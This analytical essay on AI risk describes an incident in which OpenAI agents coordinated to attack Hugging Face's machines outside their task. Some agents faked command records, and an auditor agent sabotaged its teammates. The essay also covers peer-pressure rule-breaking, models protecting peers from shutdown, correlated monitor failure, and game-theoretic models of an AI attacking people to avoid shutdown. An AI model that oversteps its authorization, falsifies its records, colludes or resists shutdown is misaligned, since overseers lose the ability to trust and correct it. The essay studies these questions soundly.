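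Many also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept its stolen access but decided against shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in.

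Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning is second-hand, because OpenAI let the investigators quote only 30 extracts, so they had to paraphrase others. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's own report for including almost no extracts.

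### Copies and rivals

About 95% of the attackers were copies of one OpenAI research model that the company had never planned to release, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same kind of task, many were working toward the same result, and they could write to each other freely and see what the others had done. Apart from the large number of attackers, these conditions are close to those in the left-hand column of Drexler's table. The number was no obstacle, because the attack didn't need every copy to take part and one refusal couldn't stop it.

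The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves against their operator's wishes, and much weaker evidence that rival systems would. An OpenAI agent and a Google agent working for competing banks would have different training and tasks, and each bank would want its own agent to report the other's misconduct. The OpenAI agents may also have been unusually ready to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some cases, which may be why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

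The agents' ways of establishing trust were also fairly crude. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted it had impersonated another by mistake. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature shows who wrote a message, but Yudkowsky's agents would also need to know whether the writer would keep its word. The investigators found few explicit trades, though agents with different goals would have to rely on them.

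But there are reasons not to dismiss the evidence. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it may be the last one people get.

Most AI agents will also be copies of a few models. If a million agents are split evenly among five companies' models, counting them as a million separate guards greatly overstates the protection they give. If one of those models were misaligned, 200,000 agents might go wrong in the same week. The optimistic argument depends on defenders having a majority of capability, and they could lose that majority quickly if it consists of a few models.

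### Monitors that fail together

Systems can also fail together without communicating. Suppose five AI monitors watch for attacks and each misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same attack with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that an attack exploits a flaw they all share, and all five miss any such attack. The chance that all five miss an attack is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵, or about 5%, nearly 160 times as high.

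| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

When monitors share a flaw, going from five to ten helps very little. Replacing one of the five with a monitor that lacks the flaw, but still misses 20% of attacks, lowers the share of attacks that every monitor misses from 5% to about 1%. The replacement could be a model from another company, or a simple rule that blocks access to certain files regardless of how any AI judges the request. The 5% figure is invented, and it assumes that attackers hit on the shared flaw by chance. An attacker that had found the flaw could use it every time, and five monitors that all shared it would not stop any of those attacks.

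The records of the Hugging Face attack were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis often favored the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy check the case, its review suggested that the first analysis might have been too severe, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

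They didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but said they weren't confident they would have caught it if it had. The research model that carried out most of the attack wasn't available to them, and they couldn't have done the work in the time they had without some AI help. Still, a model from another company would have been a more independent reader.

Monitors can also share a source of information. At least 7% of the agents' records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious tests. If an agent learned to fake entries well, even excellent monitors would all see the same false entries if they read the same record.

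Acting whenever any one monitor raises an alarm means acting on more false alarms. If each of five monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag nearly 5%. Staff who deal with that many false alarms may dismiss a real one. The June alarm at OpenAI was real, and the staff who investigated it found the message board, so in that case the monitoring worked and the mistake was in the decision afterwards.

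### Influence from one agent to another

OpenAI named four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, including "agents adopting goals from one another", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*. When the agents are copies, this is hard to tell apart from a shared flaw. On 9 July, for example, an agent on the board created a personal mailbox for messages. Another had the same idea about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, so the two probably acted alike because they were alike. About eight hours after that, an agent looked at a mailbox that another had just set up and copied the idea.

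The security company Check Point tried to isolate the second effect in an experiment described by its engineer Viljami Laurmaa in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. The company told an AI agent to prepare a financial report without opening a certain folder, which held a file the report needed. To follow the rule, the agent had to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates. Check Point had written all the updates in advance, so only the teammates' apparent behavior differed between runs.

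The agent was less likely to break the rule when its teammates argued for breaking it. It opened the folder in 33% of runs when teammates made no such argument, 17% when a teammate asked it to open the folder to return a favour, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, and 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the downsides.

Teammates who changed their minds had the opposite effect. In these runs, the teammates first agreed to obey the rule. Some later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, but they didn't ask the agent to do the same. In this series' baseline, where no teammate changed its mind, the agent broke the rule in 44% of runs. That rose to 74% when four teammates changed their minds and 98% when eight did.

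The experiment can't show whether the agent was conforming to its teammates or treating their change of mind as evidence. The agent had seen an unverified message claiming that the restriction was over, and eight teammates changing their minds could reasonably have made that message more believable. Somebody who wanted the folder opened could exploit either tendency. The agent's explanations wouldn't reveal the teammates' influence. In more than 400 violations after at least one teammate changed its mind, the agent never cited a teammate as its reason, and about nine times in ten it gave no reason at all.

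This is one vendor's study of one unnamed model, and the article ends with a recommendation for a Check Point product. Check Point adjusted the task until the agent broke the rule about half the time, which makes influence easy to detect but gives little evidence of how often agents break rules elsewhere. The direction of the result is more useful than the percentages. Someone who tests agents only with bad arguments may conclude that they resist pressure, when a few bad examples would sway them.

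A tendency to follow the group could also help defenders, since a well-behaved majority might stop an individual agent from misbehaving. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a study in which most models became less likely to follow the majority as the group grew, until large groups split into factions. The models that reasoned best stayed united in the largest groups, which in some cases had over a thousand agents. Better models may therefore form larger groups that behave alike, whether well or badly.

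### Whether models report or protect one another

Even a monitor that notices misconduct may not act on it. Researchers use the term "peer preservation" for cases in which a model misbehaves to protect another AI, for example by trying to prevent its shutdown. A monitor with this tendency might not report misconduct if it expected the report to get the other system shut down, even without any agreement between the two systems.

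*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication published in 2026, found no significant difference between models' tendency to protect an AI agent facing shutdown and their tendency to protect a human employee facing dismissal. The behaviour might therefore come from a general reluctance to see a colleague harmed, rather than from loyalty to other AI systems in particular. This would be less sinister, but a monitor that stays quiet is of little use whichever motive it has.

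The replication also found no simple trend towards better or worse behaviour. In the open-weight Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to protect their peers less, though with exceptions. More reasoning before acting made some models more protective and others less. OLMo-3-7B's tendency to protect its peers hardly changed over the later stages of training, but the kind of misbehaviour did. A company therefore can't assume that its next model will report other systems just because its last one did.

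AI agents sometimes act against one another. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, an informal experiment from 2026, put a saboteur into a team of agents running simulations. The others undid its changes, and the coordinator wrote a program that restored the approved version of the saboteur's script whenever the script differed from it. The auditor agent kept a timestamped record of every change and held back results that the saboteur could still alter.

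The saboteur in that experiment was spoiling its teammates' work, so stopping it helped them finish the job. By contrast, the misconduct on OpenAI's message board seemed likely to help the agents there pass. Two informal or accidental cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but they fit Drexler's advice to give systems opposing objectives. A checker is more likely to report cheating that makes its own task harder.

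The experiment went worst when the saboteur was the auditor. It had the authority to check the other agents' code, and used it to put errors into all the main scripts. When the other agents removed the errors, it put them back. An auditor that could read the others' work but not change it would have been able to do much less damage, although it could still have approved wrong results.

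## Deterring an attack

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Monitors that miss most attacks can still deter many, because an attacker who fears punishment may not try. The fourth premise of the optimistic argument relies on deterrence to stop many of the attackers that remain after defenders have done what they can to protect themselves. How well deterrence works depends on how often defenders detect attacks and how much an attacker has to lose.

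### How often defenders have to detect an attack

Suppose an attack is worth *G* to the attacker if nobody detects it. If defenders do detect it, it fails and the attacker loses *L*, perhaps through a fine, prison or a military response. With a detection probability of *d*, the attack is worth attempting only if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, so *d* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*). For a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. Defenders who detect one attack in four would deter this attacker, even though three in four attempts would succeed.

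| Gain if undetected | Loss if detected | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |

An attacker with almost nothing to lose will attempt an attack unless defenders detect nearly every one. The same is true of an attacker with a lot to lose if the prize is big enough, as control of the world could be.

The threshold changes if the attacker keeps its gain after detection, like a thief who has already sent the money abroad. The attack is then worthwhile whenever *G* exceeds *dL*. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, defenders now have to detect 25% of attacks. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even detecting every attack would not deter the attacker.

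Attackers also act on their own estimate of *d*, which may be wrong. Defenders can raise that estimate, for example by planting decoy files and telling attackers that some exist but not where they are.

### The attacker's dilemma

An intruder who is already inside a network faces the attacker's dilemma: they have to stay hidden while finding the valuable files, gaining permission to read them and copying them out, and the defender needs to notice only one of these steps. Security specialists often complain of the opposite problem, that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once, which describes getting into a network quite well. If each of the intruder's steps carries an independent 5% risk of detection, five steps carry a 23% risk and ten carry a 40% risk. A 23% risk is enough to deter the attacker with a gain of 10 and a loss of 40.

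A formal model of deterrence comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who introduced "covert adversaries" in 2007. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that the other party would follow the rules or that it would cheat in any way it could. A covert adversary cheats only if it is likely enough to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell gave each protocol a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the other parties detect cheating. A protocol with a factor of 25% doesn't make cheating impossible, but it deters an adversary that cheats only when the chance of detection is below 20%.

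Larger attacks are also easier to notice, since they involve more machines and more people. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, there is a 63% chance that somebody will. Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance programmes that thousands of his colleagues had kept secret. AI could remove this protection by letting an attacker replace the 100 people with AI agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely acted on their doubts about doing so.

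The dilemma is also weaker if the risks aren't independent, as when the intruder starts by switching off the system that records the later steps. Detection has to come early, because noticing the ninth of ten steps is of little use if the tenth takes a few minutes and does all the harm.

A superintelligent attacker might escape the dilemma. It could build factories underground or in space, where its rivals couldn't watch, and strike with a weapon that nobody had prepared for. If the strike succeeded, nobody would be left to punish it, so its expected loss would be close to zero. This objection assumes that the attacker could hide a very large building programme and then win with one strike. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a whole nuclear arsenal, and thinks that dozens of warheads might survive. A government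 would have to take that threat seriously, but an AI with copies in many places might not. The objection gets stronger as the attacker's lead grows, so its rivals have a reason to act while the lead is still small.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to do that. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

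The threat of sabotage is mainly between the United States and China. Each has two reasons to sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence. The other country might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. If both governments expect sabotage, neither has much reason to start building it.

A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data or code used to train a model. If that didn't work, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side time to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss which projects they would attack, to let one another verify activity in data centres, and to build them in remote areas where an attack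 would kill fewer people.

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would destroy the attacker in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make this threat work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the other side can see it coming and knows who is responsible. Enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both governments understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage clearly lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

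Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standard of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also want MAIM to keep the peace only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

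### Whether rivals would see a project in time

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI work and can damage it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the two sides could see enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a way to learn from less data may matter just as much and is far harder to spot. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, on which it had spent much less than American companies spent on similar models.

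Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack China needlessly after seeing it stockpile chips for a national cloud service. False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making a bid in a given year, and spies would report a bid 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. A report would then have only a 27% chance of being correct.

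Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they say any race to superintelligence has this problem. They expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would improve visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this reasoning circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. The state could threaten other targets until its rival agreed to inspections, but the rival would have strong reason to resist such blackmail.

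Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that MAIM would be safer than a race with no rules. But that doesn't make MAIM stable, because the same lack of information could destabilize both MAIM and such a race.

### Where to draw the line

The clearest proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and his co-authors' term for a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without people. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line in many small steps, none of them dramatic enough to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude rose gradually, and nobody treated any particular percentage as grounds for war.

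A line drawn this late also leaves little time to respond. Critics think a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

They add that deterrence doesn't require an exact threshold for retaliation. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be. But Wildeford and Delaney use a similar American threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as evidence against MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat stops China from attacking American power stations, it may also stop China from attacking American data centres.

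MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power that frontier models need. Factories and large data centres are easier to see than a change in how a company does its research, and an earlier line leaves more time to respond. But states would have to give up, or at least delay, some of the benefits of advanced AI. They would be deterring each other from building advanced AI at all, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want to deter only the most dangerous projects.

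### How much sabotage would achieve

Sabotage may slow a project down without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. Complete physical destruction is also hard to achieve. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises described in the essay, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly.

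Iskander Rehman and other researchers at RAND raised the related objection that a state loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, because it ends up without the project either way. A state that tries and fails therefore loses little more than the money it spent. In the deterrence formula, if success is worth 100 and that extra loss is 5, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter the attempt. To deter it with less reliable sabotage, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which would risk a wider war.

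Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think sabotage could be more effective than critics think. Large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney expect some of this to change as developers learn to train models across many smaller sites.

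Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on threatening missile strikes. Delaney therefore lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as one option for people who favour MAIM. But if Chinese or American saboteurs can get into a company's systems, some of the thieves who would copy its models for criminals probably can too.

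### The temptation to strike first

A state that fears falling behind may strike first. Suppose it would lose 100 if a rival got superintelligence first, and expects to lose 30 to retaliation if it destroys the rival's project now. Assuming that the strike would work and that a real bid would otherwise succeed, striking is the better choice once the state thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the bid is real. With the spies described earlier, one report raises the chance to 27%, just below that threshold, and a second raises it to 87%. The 87% figure assumes that the reports are independent. If both come from the same misread satellite picture, the second adds no evidence, but a frightened government may treat it as confirmation.

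The rival knows this too and may want to strike before it becomes a target, which is a severe case of the security dilemma. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* analyzes a game between the United States and China. When the game is played only once, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other side does. Repeating the game made competition worse, although repetition often makes cooperation easier. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first also made competition worse.

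Hendrycks and Khoja agree that rational states will inevitably escalate if there are no cooperative measures in place. They think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Agreed steps of escalation are meant to give such a government options short of war. It is hard to know whether a government would stick to those steps if it believed it had only weeks left, and no state has been in that position.

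Delaney, who co-wrote one of the critiques, later put rough numbers on the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of emerging. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but if they are roughly right, MAIM is likely enough that governments have reason to plan for it, but they couldn't rely on it. Even if it did emerge, Delaney thinks it would last only with verification, since each side would otherwise suspect the other of secretly breaking out.

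Two of Rehman's co-authors on the RAND critique have looked for ways to maintain stability without threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it. But the rideout strategy deliberately doesn't slow AI down, so it does little about the other reason for sabotage, the fear that somebody will lose control of a superintelligence. It also works against MAIM, which requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage.

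### Attackers with little to lose

All these proposals concern governments, which have territory, trade and their own survival to protect. Companies have assets, customers and licences to lose. Deterrence can fail against both, but both can at least be threatened. A group whose members want to kill as many people as possible and expect to die doing it is like the attacker in the table with a loss of zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't rely on MAIM against such groups and would instead try to keep dangerous AI out of their hands.

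A rogue AI may have little to lose by attacking. If people will shut it down as soon as they find it, whatever it has done, attacking won't make its punishment worse. It may also have copies elsewhere that would keep pursuing its goal after it is shut down. It could be easier to deter if it had a safe and legal way to get some of what it wanted, and would lose that by attacking.

Defenders can still discourage some of these attackers by making success unlikely. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to a group that doesn't fear punishment, but preparing it uses up money and people worth 2. The attack is no longer worth attempting once defenders stop more than 80% of such attacks. The group may then choose an easier target, so this protects the public only if attacks on easier targets do less harm. Many plots also need help from people who have something to lose, even if the attacker doesn't. A company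 that sells synthetic DNA, for example, doesn't want to lose its business.

### Knowing whom to punish

Deterrence by punishment also requires defenders to work out who was responsible. Suppose they can identify the attacker in only a fraction *a* of the attacks they detect. Detection still makes the attack fail, but the attacker then expects to lose only *aL*, so the threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *aL*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, defenders need to detect 20% of attacks if they can identify the attacker in every attack they detect, and 50% if they can do so in one in four.

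AI could make it harder to identify an attacker. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced systems to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods, so an attacker could hide and get a rival blamed. Punishing the wrong country weakens deterrence of later attacks, because a government that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever carries it out. This is true of sabotage that stops a project, but less true of the milder steps, which are supposed to warn the other side that worse will follow. A government will miss the warning if it thinks its data centre had an ordinary fault, and it may retaliate against the wrong country if it guesses who did it.

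The most difficult case is an attack that nobody ordered. In the exercise for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials advising the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack emerged as a key need before they could shape an international response. Tracing an attack to a machine might not show whether anyone intended it. Anyone who traced the Hugging Face attack would have found OpenAI, which had not wanted it to happen. Punishing the operator may make operators more careful, but it doesn't deter the agents. Governments also gain a new excuse, because a state could order an attack and then claim that one of its AI systems had escaped.

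## Trade and legal rights for misaligned AI systems

An AI system that expects people to shut it down no matter what it does has little incentive to behave well. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving misaligned AI systems a reason to behave well by granting them the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious, and it does little to stop malicious actors from using aligned ones.

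The case for trade and legal rights concerns AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can predict what people will do, and are moderately powerful. Such a system might escape human control or do enormous harm, but it could also lose a fight with people. People don't need to bargain with a system they can switch off, and Salib and Goldstein put today's systems in this group. A system that needed nothing from people and was certain to defeat them with little loss to itself would have no reason to bargain.

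### Why each side would attack

Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to replace it. The system has good reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is turned off. The police and government would probably take the company's side. The company gets the benefit of replacing the system but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else.

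Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between AI systems and people in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for people includes retraining an AI or controlling it completely. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
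| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is worse than the game between two holders at the start of the report, where mutual restraint was an equilibrium.

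The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of them, attackers have the advantage, and war is most wasteful when both sides attack. They accept that the real payoffs might differ and that peace might already be an equilibrium. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

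Threatening the AI with more penalties would barely change its choice. It already expects people to shut it down if they can, so, like some other attackers, it has little to lose.

### Why a ban on shutdown is not enough

One obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete AI systems or change their goals. The company could still make its AI work for it nearly all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The payoffs become:

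| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This seems to keep the peace while people exploit the AI, because the AI gets more by obeying than by attacking, and people get more by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. But the peace would break down if people became kinder and left the AI alone, because it would then get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

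Small changes to the payoffs can also make this peace impossible. In the default game, if people attack and the AI doesn't resist, people get 5,000 and the AI gets nothing. The ban moves 1,500 from people to the AI. It has to move more than 1,000, or the AI will prefer to attack, and it has to leave people more than 3,000, or they will prefer to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can hold only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, as in one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, the default game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no ban of this kind can meet both conditions.

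People would also have a lasting reason to repeal the ban, because everything the AI gains from it comes out of their share. An AI that expected a repeal would face the default game again, where attacking is the better choice.

### How contracts change the game

Trade can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does. Without courts, someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the other side gets 0. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so sensible people wouldn't trade. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain. With enforceable contracts, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computer time to use for its own goals.

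A contract between humans and misaligned AI systems not to attack each other would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts because each one is too small for a breach to threaten the courts themselves.

The AI would also need property rights, or its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. And it would need to be able to sue for damage, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants for their money. Foreign lenders couldn't recover loans from merchants in the Inquisition's prisons, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants at all.

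Salib and Goldstein would withhold other rights. An AI with a right to improve or copy itself could gain strength too quickly, and one with broad privacy rights could do so in secret. Secrecy also makes war more likely because each side may misjudge its chances of winning. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have the right to vote.

### How much future trade peace requires

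A side can gain from a successful attack only once, but it can keep gaining from trade. After 1,667 trades worth 3 each, it has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get from attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace is better for both sides if they expect to keep trading beyond that point.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which means valuing a gain next year less than the same gain today. If each trade is worth *δ* times as much as the one before it, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would still prefer peace if it discounted the future by up to about 20% a year, but with one trade a month, that limit falls to less than 1% a year.

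As a rough rule, an AI gains more from trade than from attacking if the yearly gain from trade, as a share of what an attack would bring, exceeds the discount rate plus the yearly chance that trade will end. If an attack would bring 5,000, trade has to bring in about 250 a year at a discount rate of 5%, or about 750 if there is also a 10% chance each year that people will repeal the AI's rights.

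Even then, trade requires both sides to expect peace. An AI that is sure people will attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If the AI expects people to trade with probability *p*, and continued trade is worth *V*, trading is better when *pV* is greater than 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* has to exceed 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

| Trades the AI expects | Total value | How sure it must be that people will trade |
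|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

The minimum of 1,667 trades is therefore enough only for an AI that is almost certain that people intend to trade. Salib and Goldstein think legislation protecting AI property could help even if it didn't change the payoffs, because it would be a public and perhaps costly signal of that intention.

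The two sides also can't both know in advance which trade will be the last. If they did, the last few trades would be worth far less than an attack, so each side would want to strike first. The same reasoning would then apply to every earlier trade.

Evidence that trade encourages peace comes from human societies. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies linking it with conflict. This evidence may not apply to AI systems that can copy themselves and don't need human labour.

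### What people would have left to sell

At first people would have plenty to sell, because they own the computers and an AI would need computer time. Once AIs had acquired those resources, peace would last only if people's work was still worth paying for. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AI at some jobs for a while, perhaps including delicate manual work. After that, their argument relies on comparative advantage.

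Hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are can make sense if doing it yourself would keep you from something more valuable. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300, so the lawyer hires her. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use its own processing power to find primes.

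An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Whether people have any work could depend on which of these is scarce. Suppose a job would take an AI-controlled robot 20 units a day of the scarce resource. If chips are scarce, hiring a person saves 20 units of chip time, and the AI can give them food or medicine in return that it can easily provide. If energy is scarce, and feeding, housing and warming the person takes 100 units a day, hiring them uses 80 units more than using the robot. The AI then gains nothing by paying a wage that people can live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

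Some people hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead. That might happen, but the AI would also want more chips, and chip factories need energy and land. Comparative advantage means only that some exchange would leave both sides better off than none. It doesn't guarantee that wages will keep people alive, or that the AI will gain more by hiring people than by taking what they own.

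People would also have to keep finding new work as AI improved, possibly every few years. They could at least tell from prices which work the AI would pay for. Salib and Goldstein also suggest limiting AI's progress at some jobs that people do well, which would protect wages but deny people some of the benefits of AI.

### When patience favours attack

In the trade game, a patient AI is safer than an impatient one because the rewards of peace arrive slowly. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds instead that a patient AI is less safe.

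In this model, an AI earns a reward *r* in each period until people shut it down, which they do with probability *p* per period. It values a reward in the next period at *γ* times the same reward now. If it never attacks, it can expect *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)) in total. If it attacks at once, it pays a cost *C*, always wins, and earns *r* in every later period, for a total of *γr*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. The gain from attacking, which Saklakov calls Δ, is the second total minus the first. With *r* set to 1, the results are:

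| *γ* | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of peace | Value of attack, before its cost | Highest cost at which attack pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The most patient AI would give up almost 49 periods' reward to escape a 1% risk of shutdown, while the least patient wouldn't attack even if attacking required no sacrifice. An aligned AI never attacks in this model because disobeying people is itself an enormous loss to it.

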